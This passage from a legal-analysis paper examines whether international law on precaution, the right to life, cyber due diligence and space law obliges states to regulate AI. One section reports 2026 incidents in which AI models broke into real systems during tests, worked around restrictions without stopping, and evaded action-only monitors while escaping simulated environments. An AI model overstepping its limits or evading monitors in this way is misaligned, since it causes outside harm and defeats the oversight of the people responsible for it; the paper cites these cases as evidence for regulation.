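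The strong version of the precautionary principle would be difficult to apply literally to general-purpose AI. A drug company tests a medicine for a particular use, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and no developer can prove that no use will ever cause serious harm. It would be more realistic to require evidence about specified dangers, such as whether the model can attack power grids or whether thieves could copy it.

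### How courts have treated precaution

In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea acted cautiously without endorsing a legal principle of precaution. Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan was catching extra tuna under an "experimental" programme. All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever, but disagreed on whether it had begun to recover. Japan argued that it needed the experimental catch to find out. Australia and New Zealand asked the judges to order all three countries to follow the "precautionary principle" until an arbitral tribunal could decide the case.

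Instead of using that phrase, the judges wrote that the parties should act with "prudence and caution". Although they admitted that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, they voted 18 to 4 to hold the countries to their last agreed annual catches of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. Japan could continue its experiments only if the other two agreed or if it counted the fish against its quota. AI developers make an argument like Japan's when they say that they must build powerful models to learn how dangerous they are. It may be worth considering the tribunal's solution for AI too, allowing the research but capping the total risk.

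The order is a fairly weak precedent. Treves (1999), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, wrote that he understood his colleagues' reluctance to say whether precaution was binding custom. He thought they did not need to decide, because caution is inherent in a temporary order. The arbitral tribunal ruled in 2000 that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the limits.

Precaution has had less success in trade law. In the Hormones case, the EU defended its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones partly by arguing that precaution was a customary rule. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declined to decide whether it was. In a passage that Druzin and colleagues cite, the judges wrote that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. They added that it could not by itself override the trade agreement. The EU lost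 because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The judges did allow governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from "qualified and respected sources".

In the 2006 Biotech case, about the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops, a WTO panel again declined to decide whether precaution is a principle of general or customary international law. It noted that no international court had yet recognised it as one. Trade law therefore contains a limited form of the permissive version, under which a government may act while the evidence is incomplete, but only within the rules of the agreement.

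Argentina tried to use the strong version in its dispute with Uruguay over pulp mills. It argued that their 1975 river treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove that the mills were safe. The International Court of Justice accepted in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) that precaution might help to interpret the treaty, but not that it shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. The state that asserts a fact has to prove it, though the other state should cooperate by providing evidence it holds.

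*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* treats precaution as one of the general principles that the court could apply under Article 38(1)(c) of its Statute. Both countries had invoked such principles, and the judge complained that his colleagues "preferred not to dwell upon them".

A 2011 seabed case gave precaution a firmer legal basis. Private companies can explore for minerals on the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them, and the regulations for this work require sponsoring states to apply Principle 15. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that the regulations turned this non-binding statement into a binding obligation. The tribunal's seabed chamber also held that precaution is "an integral part" of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence, so it applies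 even where no regulation mentions it.

The chamber also set a minimum level of evidence for precaution, which Principle 15 does not. A sponsoring state must act when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". It must also use its own law to make the companies it sponsors take a precautionary approach. The chamber saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states in general.

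This opinion is probably the best precedent for AI, because it concerns states that let private companies do something new whose effects nobody fully understands. The comparison is limited because the deep seabed belongs to no state and a treaty requires companies working there to have a state sponsor, whereas international law doesn't require a sponsor for a developer training a model in its own country.

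The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion adopted much of the chamber's reasoning. The judges agreed that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk. But they said that precaution, "where applicable, guides States" in working out what the duty to prevent significant harm requires. They listed it among several "guiding principles" for interpreting the law, separately from the rules that apply most directly, such as the duty to prevent harm. They also called it the "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, which avoided a long dispute over the term. The United States, among others, prefers "approach" because it sounds less like a binding rule.

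Under current law, precaution mainly makes an existing duty stricter. If State B complained about State A's failure to regulate a model that might attack power grids, A could not defend itself merely by pointing out that experts disagree about the danger. But B would first have to show that A's duty to prevent harm extends to cyberattacks, and precaution does not establish that.

### Pfizer and the risk of losing control of AI

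The EU's courts have the most developed case law on how much evidence precaution requires. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines useless. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. Its argument was fairly strong because the EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had first raised the concern.

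In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban but ruled that a government may not base a precautionary measure on conjecture or a "purely hypothetical" risk. The available scientific data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it conclusively. Public authorities must also obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts. They can depart from the experts' conclusions only if they give reasons and have evidence of similar quality.

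The most feared risk from AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Druzin and colleagues support this risk mainly with theoretical arguments, statements by prominent experts and a 2022 survey of researchers. That evidence would be weak under *Pfizer*, because a survey of experts' beliefs doesn't establish whether data support them.

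Better evidence was available by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports further unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated environments, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

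The risk that a model will cross boundaries and do damage outside its developer's systems is therefore no longer hypothetical in the *Pfizer* sense. The risk that people will permanently lose control is harder to judge. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins and said a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. It could still suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A sceptical judge might see these incidents as careless security, which governments already know how to regulate.

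But *Pfizer* does not require evidence of the final disaster. The EU had not shown that virginiamycin in feed had made any patient untreatable, but it had evidence about the steps that could lead there, including signs that resistance could pass from animals to people. The incidents of 2026 similarly provide evidence for some steps towards a loss of control, such as models ignoring restrictions and evading monitors, but much less for the later steps, in which a model would have to keep operating while people tried to shut it down.

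An EU court would therefore probably accept these data as a basis for requiring secure testing environments, independent evaluations and incident reports. A complete ban on training powerful models would be harder to defend, because EU law also requires measures to be proportionate and the evidence of extinction risk is still mostly theoretical. *Pfizer* would also only permit the EU to act. It did not concern a government that had refused to act, and it does not bind states outside the EU.

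### From the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to regulate AI, on the grounds that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life requires states to protect people from threats.

The case for extending precaution to AI rests partly on treaties on the climate, the sea, chemicals and biotechnology, and on an EU judgment that extended precaution from the environment to health and consumer safety. It also rests on the argument that precaution was always meant to protect people, since the first principle of the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. That argument is a good reason to extend precaution to AI, but it is not evidence that states have accepted the extension.

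Druzin and colleagues cite opposing authorities in their notes, including WTO decisions and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who wrote in 2007 that precaution in general international law "is restricted to the environment". More recent support is also mostly environmental. Qian (2025), in *Interpretation and application of general international law*, includes precaution among the principles of general international law, but only for protecting the sea. Völkerrechtsblog's *Climate Advisory Opinions and the Emergence of General Principles* (2026) argues that the ICJ and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights now use precaution as a general principle, because it appears in several fields of law and helps fill gaps between treaties, but acknowledges that neither court called it one.

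The ICJ's list of guiding principles leaves open whether precaution is also a general principle. A principle can be both, since the list includes equity, which the judges, quoting an older case, described as "a general principle directly applicable as law". But they did not describe precaution this way, despite an obvious opportunity to do so.

The claim about the right to life is much stronger. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, protects this right, as do regional treaties in Europe, the Americas and Africa. Courts agree that a state must protect people from some dangers as well as refrain from killing them unlawfully, but they disagree about how certain and how close the danger must be.

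Osman v United Kingdom (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights applied a narrow test, asking whether the police knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person. The risk of extinction from AI would fail that test because it is neither immediate nor directed at anyone in particular.

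The same court has used a broader test for dangerous activities. In Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. The court held that the right to life requires states to regulate such activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. It applied similar reasoning in Budayeva v Russia (2008), after mudslides hit a town whose authorities had neglected its defences. Druzin and colleagues read these cases as precautionary. But experts had warned of the methane explosion two years earlier, and specialists had warned the Russian authorities, so both cases support a duty to act on known dangers more than on uncertain ones.

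Tătar v Romania (2009) is closer to their argument, because the court expressly relied on precaution. A family lived near a gold mine that used cyanide. The father could not prove that the mine had made his son's asthma worse, but Romania still lost because it had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public. However, the court decided the case under the right to private and family life, not the right to life.

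The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 covenant, goes further than Osman in its General Comment 36. It requires states to act on "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. It also endorses a precautionary approach, though only for the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite the committee's decision in Daniel Billy v Australia (2022), on the threat to islanders from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. They do not mention that the committee found violations of the islanders' rights to family life and culture but not of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A state accused of neglecting a future danger from AI could make the same argument.

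It is also unclear whether people abroad can rely on the right. The Inter-American Court said in 2017 that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause environmental damage that harms people in other countries. In Duarte Agostinho (2024), the European court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. This matters less for extinction than for most cross-border harm, because the host state's own population would also be at risk and could bring the claim.

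Even if both premises are correct, they support only a modest conclusion. Courts give governments wide choice in how they meet their obligations, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form AI regulation should take. A government with no relevant rules, no testing and no plan for emergencies would probably be in breach, but one that required developers to test their models could argue that it had done enough, and a court would hesitate to disagree.

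The argument would be safer if it relied less on precaution as a general principle. General Comment 36 already covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and the incidents of 2026 make at least some deaths from uncontrolled AI foreseeable, for example if a model disrupted a hospital. A lawyer could base a duty to regulate on that danger without relying on precaution. The resulting rules on testing and containment would also reduce the risk of extinction, although the duty would not extend to purely speculative scenarios.

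### Whether precaution forbids every option

The right to life can also count against restricting AI, because a rule that delays a useful medical system may lead to deaths. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to precaution in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In a passage that Druzin and colleagues quote, he wrote that the precautionary principle "threatens to be paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Every choice carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against taking such risks forbids every choice. People who think that precaution favors a clear course of action usually consider only one of the dangers.

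Suppose, using invented figures, that a government must decide whether to allow the release of a new AI model that would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year for the next five years. Some experts fear that people could lose control of it, causing a disaster that would kill 50 million. The government can allow the release now, ban it, or delay it by six months for tests and repairs that would cut the chance of a disaster by four-fifths. Compared with a safe release now, the delay would mean 5,000 more deaths and the ban 50,000 more. The table shows the expected deaths for each option, calculated as these additional deaths plus the chance of a disaster multiplied by 50 million.

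| Chance of disaster if released now | Release now | Delay six months | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 5,100 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 | 105,000 | 50,000 |

A strict rule against any option that might cause many deaths would forbid all three, as Sunstein predicted. Comparing expected deaths does identify a best option, but which one depends on the chance of disaster. Releasing the model is best if the chance is below about 1 in 8,000, a ban is best if it is above about 1 in 220, and the delay is best in between. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the government cannot use this comparison to choose, because each option is best somewhere in that range.

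Sunstein accepted that precaution is legitimate when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. For such cases he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should allow a large margin of safety but choose the least costly way to achieve it. Druzin and colleagues use Sunstein's position against critics of AI regulation such as John McGinnis, an American law professor who relies on Sunstein's book to argue that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not.

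In the example, the principle gives the government a good reason not to release the model at once. It also favours the delay over the ban, because the delay would remove four-fifths of the danger and lead to 5,000 deaths, while the ban would remove the rest but lead to another 45,000. But if the government decided that even a small remaining chance of 50 million deaths was unacceptable, it would have to choose the ban.

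The reply to Sunstein works less well if delaying the model could also be catastrophic, for example because the model might help stop a pandemic that would kill 50 million people. The *Pfizer* test can help by excluding either catastrophe if it has no scientific support. If both have some support, the government again has to compare probabilities it does not know.

The example also assumes that the government controls whether anyone releases such a model. If a developer in another country releases a similar one the next day, the ban still leads to 50,000 deaths at home but may not prevent any harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution therefore requires states to cooperate. They cite a 2001 dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to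 exchange information about the risks and devise ways of dealing with them. But the tribunal did not grant Ireland's request for an order keeping the plant closed.

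## Due diligence in cyber operations

Cyber operations are the closest precedent for applying due diligence to AI, because governments have spent more than a decade trying to extend the duty to a new technology without a treaty. Hackers hide their identity and attack through computers in several countries. The victim can often trace an attack to another state's territory but cannot prove that the government there took part. If that government has a duty to stop the attack, the victim has a legal claim even without that proof. Cybercrime treaties do not supply this duty, since they mainly require states to make hacking a crime and to help one another prosecute it. The argument has therefore centred on the Corfu Channel judgment, which held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

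### From a UN norm to the Tallinn Manual

In a 2015 report, a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on norms for how states should behave online. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information and communications technologies. Coco and de Souza Dias, who later applied due diligence to AI, point out in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021) that the experts expressly called this a "voluntary, non-binding norm". The report also says that states "must not" use proxies to commit such acts, but only that they "should seek to ensure" that private groups do not commit them from their territory. This wording suggests that the experts could agree on a legal ban on using proxies but not on a legal duty to control private hackers.

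A second group of experts restated the norm in 2021. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), the group said that other states can expect a government to take "reasonable steps", within its capacity, to stop ongoing harmful activity, but not to monitor everything on its networks. It also said that an affected state should notify the state where the activity originates. The restatement made the norm more practical but left it voluntary.

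*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017 between the two reports, takes a different view of the law. It is the second edition of a manual on how international law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Estonia. The lawyers agreed unanimously that due diligence is already binding. Under Rule 6, a state must not let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and cause them "serious adverse consequences". Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

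The manual is neither binding nor NATO policy. Its experts took the requirement about other states' rights from Corfu Channel, but they borrowed the requirement about serious consequences by analogy from environmental law. At least seven governments have since used the phrase "serious adverse consequences" in their statements, and Ireland cites the manual for it. A private text can influence custom by giving governments wording that they adopt as their own view of the law.

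### Which governments accept a binding duty

*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026. An earlier count by the Council of Europe found 35 states and two international organisations. Not all of these positions discuss due diligence. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, a page in a public database of legal positions, quotes 27 texts on the subject from 24 states and the African Union, the latest from April 2024. The table sorts these texts by their wording.

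| View of the duty | Who holds it, with the year of each text |
|---|---|
| Binding | African Union (2024), Austria (2024), Costa Rica (2023), Czech Republic (2020, 2024), Denmark (2023), Estonia (2019, 2021), France (2019), Germany (2021), Ireland (2023), Italy (2021), Japan (2021), Netherlands (2019), Norway (2021), Romania (2021), Sweden (2022), Switzerland (2021) |
| Not established as binding | Israel (2020), New Zealand (2020), United Kingdom (2021), United States (2021) |
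| Undecided or unclear | Australia (2020), Canada (2022), China (2021), Poland (2022), Singapore (2021) |

Fifteen states accept a binding duty of due diligence and four do not. Finland can be added to the first group and Argentina to the second, because at UN talks on 11 February 2020 Finland described the duty as an obligation and Argentina denied that it existed. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* puts the number of supporters at over 25, but it counts Poland, which wrote only that states "should exercise due care", and refers to Latin American statements that only suggest support.

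Canada has said that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule and that it is still studying the question, though lawyers often list it among the states that treat due diligence as voluntary. China wrote that no state "shall" knowingly allow harmful use of its territory, which sounds binding, but it cited no legal source.

Regional statements cover many more countries. The African Union, which has 55 members, clearly accepts a binding duty in its position. In November 2024 the EU adopted a common declaration on international law in cyberspace for its 27 members. Most NATO allies with a published position regard due diligence as binding, according to a 2026 paper from the centre behind the Tallinn Manual, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Ten allies had stated a position only through the EU declaration, and five, including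 Turkey, had published nothing. Joint texts are weaker evidence than national ones, because a government may go along with a text it would not have written itself.

Most states that have addressed due diligence in cyber operations accept it as a binding duty. However, 156 of the UN's 193 members have published no national position, and the Cyber Law Toolkit quotes nothing on due diligence from Russia or India. Customary international law also requires general practice as well as acceptance, and most of the evidence from the states that have addressed the duty consists of statements.

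The United Kingdom argued that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of due diligence for cyberspace, because states had called norm 13(c) non-binding. This does not quite follow, since states can recommend conduct that the law already requires. Coco and de Souza Dias, whose research the Japanese government funded, reject the search for a cyber-specific rule. In their view, existing international law applies online by default, so anyone who claims an exception has to prove it. The ICJ took a similar approach to nuclear weapons in 1996.

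But the approach works only if a general duty exists. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that Albania had conceded the principle in the Corfu Channel case, so the judges stated it without hearing arguments against it. The judgment is therefore somewhat weaker support for a general duty than its wording suggests.

Israel rejected a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. It pointed out that the duty has developed mainly in environmental law, where the state usually controls or oversees the dangerous activity, such as a polluting power plant. Cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised, and Israel saw little practice there beyond voluntary cooperation between national computer emergency teams. Training the most capable AI models looks more like running a power plant, because a small number of large companies do it in data centres that governments can find and inspect. Israel's argument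 therefore supports accepting the duty for AI development, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights and the copies spread.

The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal acceptance needed to establish a general obligation of due diligence. It added that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity", but did not explain the basis for that "must". In practice, this is close to the minimum that Japan believes the binding duty requires, which also starts with a credible notification from another state.

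### What a state has to know

Supporters of a binding duty agree that a state must act on attacks it knows about, but they are more divided over attacks it missed. New Zealand would limit any binding duty to actual knowledge. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and the African Union also include attacks the state should have known about (constructive knowledge). Including constructive knowledge makes the duty easier to enforce because the victim can rely on objective evidence instead of proving what foreign officials knew.

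Norway suggests that, under the test, a state is more likely to be at fault for missing an attack that uses publicly known, easily detected malware than for missing one that uses sophisticated new malware. By the same logic, a state would have a better excuse if the attack came from an AI model using an ability that nobody had thought to test. Austria and the African Union follow the ICJ in saying that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge. Ireland accepts constructive knowledge in principle but admits that states do not share an understanding of when it is enough.

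### Attacks that only pass through

An attack from State C on State B may cross a cable in State A. Australia, the Czech Republic, Norway, Romania and the African Union include operations routed through a state's territory in due diligence. Austria mentions only activity that emanates from infrastructure in the state's territory. Under the Dutch position, if attackers used servers in another country against the Netherlands, the Dutch government could ask that country to shut them down, wherever the attackers were.

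This disagreement probably matters less than it seems. A government rarely knows what is in the encrypted traffic crossing its cables, so the knowledge requirement would usually excuse it anyway. A rented server is different because it may hold the attackers' tools for weeks, and the host country can find it and switch it off.

If a person in State C carries out a cyberattack with an AI model that runs in State A, the servers in A are more like a server rented for the attack than a cable that carries its traffic. They also do more than store the attacker's tools, since the model may be choosing each step of the attack. The company that runs the model can usually see the instructions it receives and can close the account. State A would therefore find it hard to argue that the attack merely passed through its territory.

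### Monitoring and privacy

A duty that includes constructive knowledge seems to require some effort to look for attacks. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, goes further, arguing that a duty to monitor cyber networks and infrastructure is the most important step in preventing cyber harm to other states. The argument has some force, because without a duty to monitor, a government could reduce its duties by remaining ignorant.

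As a description of current law, however, it has little support. The Tallinn experts saw no need for states to monitor cyber activities on their territory. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway have written that states need not monitor everything. These statements leave room for narrower monitoring. Costa Rica expects "a reasonable degree of vigilance", and Ireland would require preventive measures once a state is aware of an identifiable risk.

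Okwori mentions privacy but does not analyse it. Privacy is difficult to separate from due diligence, because some governments treat human rights as a limit on the duty. Austria states that no one may use due diligence as an excuse to infringe them. A government can look for sudden surges in traffic without reading anyone's messages, but it may have to inspect their content to find hidden commands to malware. Some scholars distinguish this security scanning from surveillance. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* doubts that the distinction would hold in practice and warns that authoritarian governments could use a duty to monitor as a reason to control their citizens.

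A more limited duty would apply only after a credible report about a particular server or group. This would protect privacy better, but the first victim would have to suffer an attack, or at least detect one, before anyone investigated.

A state could require AI developers to monitor for specified dangers, such as attempts to attack power grids, and to report serious cases without giving officials access to ordinary conversations. This would still affect privacy, since people discuss illnesses and legal problems with chatbots, and some would not want developers to read those conversations either.

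### Stopping an attack or preventing it

The Tallinn experts limited the duty to ending attacks, and Norway sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent them. Canada, which has not decided whether the duty is binding, expects action against operations that are "ongoing or temporally imminent". Austria goes further, holding that a state must maintain enough government infrastructure and capacity to act when it learns of an attack, and must at least inform the victim.

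Coco and de Souza Dias propose precautions including criminal laws against hacking, technical means of tracing attacks, a central authority for cybersecurity, trained staff and cooperation with other countries. How much of this the law requires is uncertain. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* suggests that even a poor state might have to set up an emergency response team, but that this could mean little more than giving other governments the contact details of a few officials.

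The difference between stopping an attack and preventing one matters more as attacks become faster. A ministry that needs a day to verify a foreign warning may be able to help against a gang that spends weeks inside a network, but it would be too late against an AI agent that finishes in an hour.

### Serious harm when nothing breaks

Most supporters require some minimum level of harm. The Netherlands says that the consequences need not include physical damage. The Czech Republic would count serious interference with critical infrastructure, including healthcare, while Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, can force a hospital to cancel surgeries even though all its machines still work. A long hospital shutdown would probably meet the threshold for most of the governments that have discussed it.

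There is less agreement about harm to information and opinion. Costa Rica would include disinformation campaigns that harm individuals. The Tallinn experts could not agree on a precise threshold, and Italy wants further discussion. China's statement covers activities that "undermine national security or interests" and does not refer to the victim's legal rights. A government could interpret that wording as requiring other countries to close websites that criticise it.

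The harm must also affect a right of the victim state. An attack that disables its power grid very likely does. Theft of government emails is harder to classify, because international law has no general ban on spying. Small AI-assisted frauds against individuals could fail both requirements, unless a court added the losses together and accepted that they affect the state's own rights.

### Accusations between states

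No state appears to have formally accused another of breaching a due diligence duty in cyberspace. The nearest example followed the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. The FBI attributed the attack to a criminal group called DarkSide. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the group was based in Russia and the authorities there had "some responsibility to deal with this".

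Biden did not say that Russia had broken the law. A legal accusation would have been awkward for the United States, which told the UN that year that it saw no basis for a general duty. EU governments had also avoided accusing anyone in April 2020, when they called on "every country" to exercise due diligence against hackers exploiting the pandemic. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang, REvil, after receiving information from the United States. So specific information and political pressure can sometimes bring results without a legal claim, although this cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

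States also have reasons to avoid making such accusations. The accuser may have to reveal how it traced the attack, and other countries could then judge it by the same standard. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* cites a leaked tool that the US National Security Agency used to track known hacking groups, and infers that states could often stop attacks but choose not to, partly to protect their own secret capabilities. The lack of accusations makes custom harder to prove. It would be much better evidence than another position paper if a government demanded action as a legal right and the other state complied or defended its conduct in legal terms.

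### The Oxford Process and the call for action on AI

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of international lawyers formed the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace. They issued joint statements, without waiting for governments to agree, on what they considered existing law to be on subjects including healthcare, elections and infrastructure. More than 130 scholars and practitioners supported the healthcare statement in a personal capacity, accepting that states already have duties to prevent attacks from their territory on the healthcare sector.

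Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the group. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, he said other efforts to develop norms had "all stalemated", so the lawyers tried a grassroots approach. He said governments tend to accept norms that someone has firmly declared, because "you can't beat something with nothing". According to Koh, the UN has since quoted the group's work.

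The statements have practical advantages. Agreeing that a state must act against people attacking hospitals is easier than settling the legal status of due diligence in general, and lawyers can draft a page on hospitals in weeks. But the signatories chose to take part, and none signed for a government. Under Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute, their work is at most an aid to determining the law. Governments openly disagree about due diligence, and a hundred signatures cannot resolve that disagreement, although they may influence governments that have not yet taken a position.

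Koh has said that the group also plans to address AI. Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (16 September 2026) that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Walton had earlier argued that the duty to prevent transboundary harm extends to cyberspace. The Oxford method could produce a statement on AI quickly, perhaps on attacks against hospitals or on warning other countries about dangerous models. Such a statement would be most credible on uses of AI that existing duties plainly cover. The lawyers would be proposing new law if they addressed the licensing of AI development, where there is hardly any state practice.

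### The UN's permanent cyber forum

A UN working group open to all members ended in July 2025. The application of international law was among its most disputed subjects. The group handed its work to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as an open forum for state-led discussions. The Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

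UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that delegates debated international law on 22 July, alongside other business. The forum has not settled whether due diligence is binding. Of its two thematic groups for more detailed work, one covers new threats to critical infrastructure and the other covers the capacity to protect it. The lack of a group devoted to law is understandable after years of deadlock, but the existing groups could still make the duty easier to apply. If more countries had working emergency response teams, fewer could claim that they were unable to act on a warning.

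Several delegations described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws automatically and makes attacks easier for people with few resources. There was also a request not to duplicate discussions of AI in other UN bodies. Avoiding duplication could leave a gap, since an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers is a problem for both cybersecurity and AI governance.

### What the cyber record means for AI

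If someone in State A uses an AI model to attack State B's power grid, the national positions on cyber operations already apply, because they concern the attack and its effects, whatever tool the attacker uses. State B would not need a new rule for AI, but it would still face the dispute over whether the duty of due diligence is binding.

The positions are less useful when there is no human attacker, as when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Many governments write about "wrongful" or "malicious" activity, and Ireland's preventive duty applies where people "intend" to carry out harmful operations. Norway and Costa Rica provide a better basis for these cases because they also apply the duty to prevent transboundary harm. Norway extends it to hazardous activities of any kind, and Costa Rica to activities that are lawful in themselves. Of the states that supported a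 binding duty, only these two had relied on that principle by 2023, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*.

Another serious problem is that the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, does not accept the general duty. If a binding custom forms, the United States could argue that it objected persistently from the start. A state that fears an attack by an American model should therefore send Washington a detailed warning as early as possible. The warning would let the victim rely on the United States' own stated position that a notified state must take reasonable steps.

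Governments now writing voluntary norms on AI could take a precaution from cyber diplomacy. The United Kingdom cited the 2015 norm's non-binding label as evidence against a binding rule. To prevent the same argument about AI, governments could state in each declaration that it does not replace or weaken any duty they already have.

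## Space law: general principles that became a treaty

In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of broad principles for outer space, and just over three years later states turned most of them into a binding treaty. The treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, a rule states agreed on when hardly any companies operated there. Governments still disagree on the similar question of whether a state must stop private hackers on its territory from attacking other countries, and no treaty yet makes states responsible for what their companies do with AI.

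### From declaration to treaty

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. On 13 December 1963, when only the Soviet Union and the United States had put satellites into orbit on their own rockets, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of nine principles for activities in space. The declaration was soft law, stating that countries "should be guided" by the principles. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October. Parts of the treaty are almost identical to the declaration (United Nations, 2002). Another 1963 resolution, against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, became the basis of the treaty's Article IV. More than 110 states have joined the treaty, including all the major space powers.

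The superpowers disagreed about private companies in space. The Soviet Union originally wanted to ban them, while the American company AT&T had a communications satellite in orbit by 1962. The compromise let companies operate but made their governments responsible for what they did. This rule, Article VI, came almost word for word from the Soviet draft, according to the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The American delegate accepted it after one small change to the term for private bodies. Soviet lawyers saw it as a way to ensure that space relations stayed between governments, whatever each country allowed its own businesses to do.

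### What the main articles require

Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether by "governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". They must ensure that these activities comply with the treaty. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. In most other fields, a company's act counts as the state's own only if it meets the legal test for attribution. On the traditional reading, Article VI removes that requirement for space activities.

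Some scholars read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty more narrowly. According to Nelson, Curtis Schmeichel and Steven Bartz argue that "national activities" means the nation's own activities, so a private mission counts only if ordinary rules attribute it to the state. The state would only have to authorise and supervise other private missions. This reading fits badly with the article's express mention of non-governmental entities, and Nelson accepts that state practice supports the traditional reading. The narrow reading would also create a loophole, because purely private missions might not have to comply with the treaty at all.

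Nelson thinks the two readings would usually lead to the same result, since a state may not authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. The results could differ if a properly supervised company broke the rules. The state would be responsible on the traditional reading, but on the narrow one it could defend itself by showing that it had supervised the company properly, a defence that resembles due diligence.

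Article VII makes a state liable for damage an object causes to other parties if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it.

Article IX contains the treaty's most loosely defined duties. States must act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties and avoid harmful contamination of space. A state that has "reason to believe" its planned activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' activities must consult them before going ahead, but it does not need their consent. A state that fears such interference from someone else's plans may request consultation. The treaty does not define harmful interference, and the state planning the activity first judges whether it needs to consult anyone.

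### Two standards of liability

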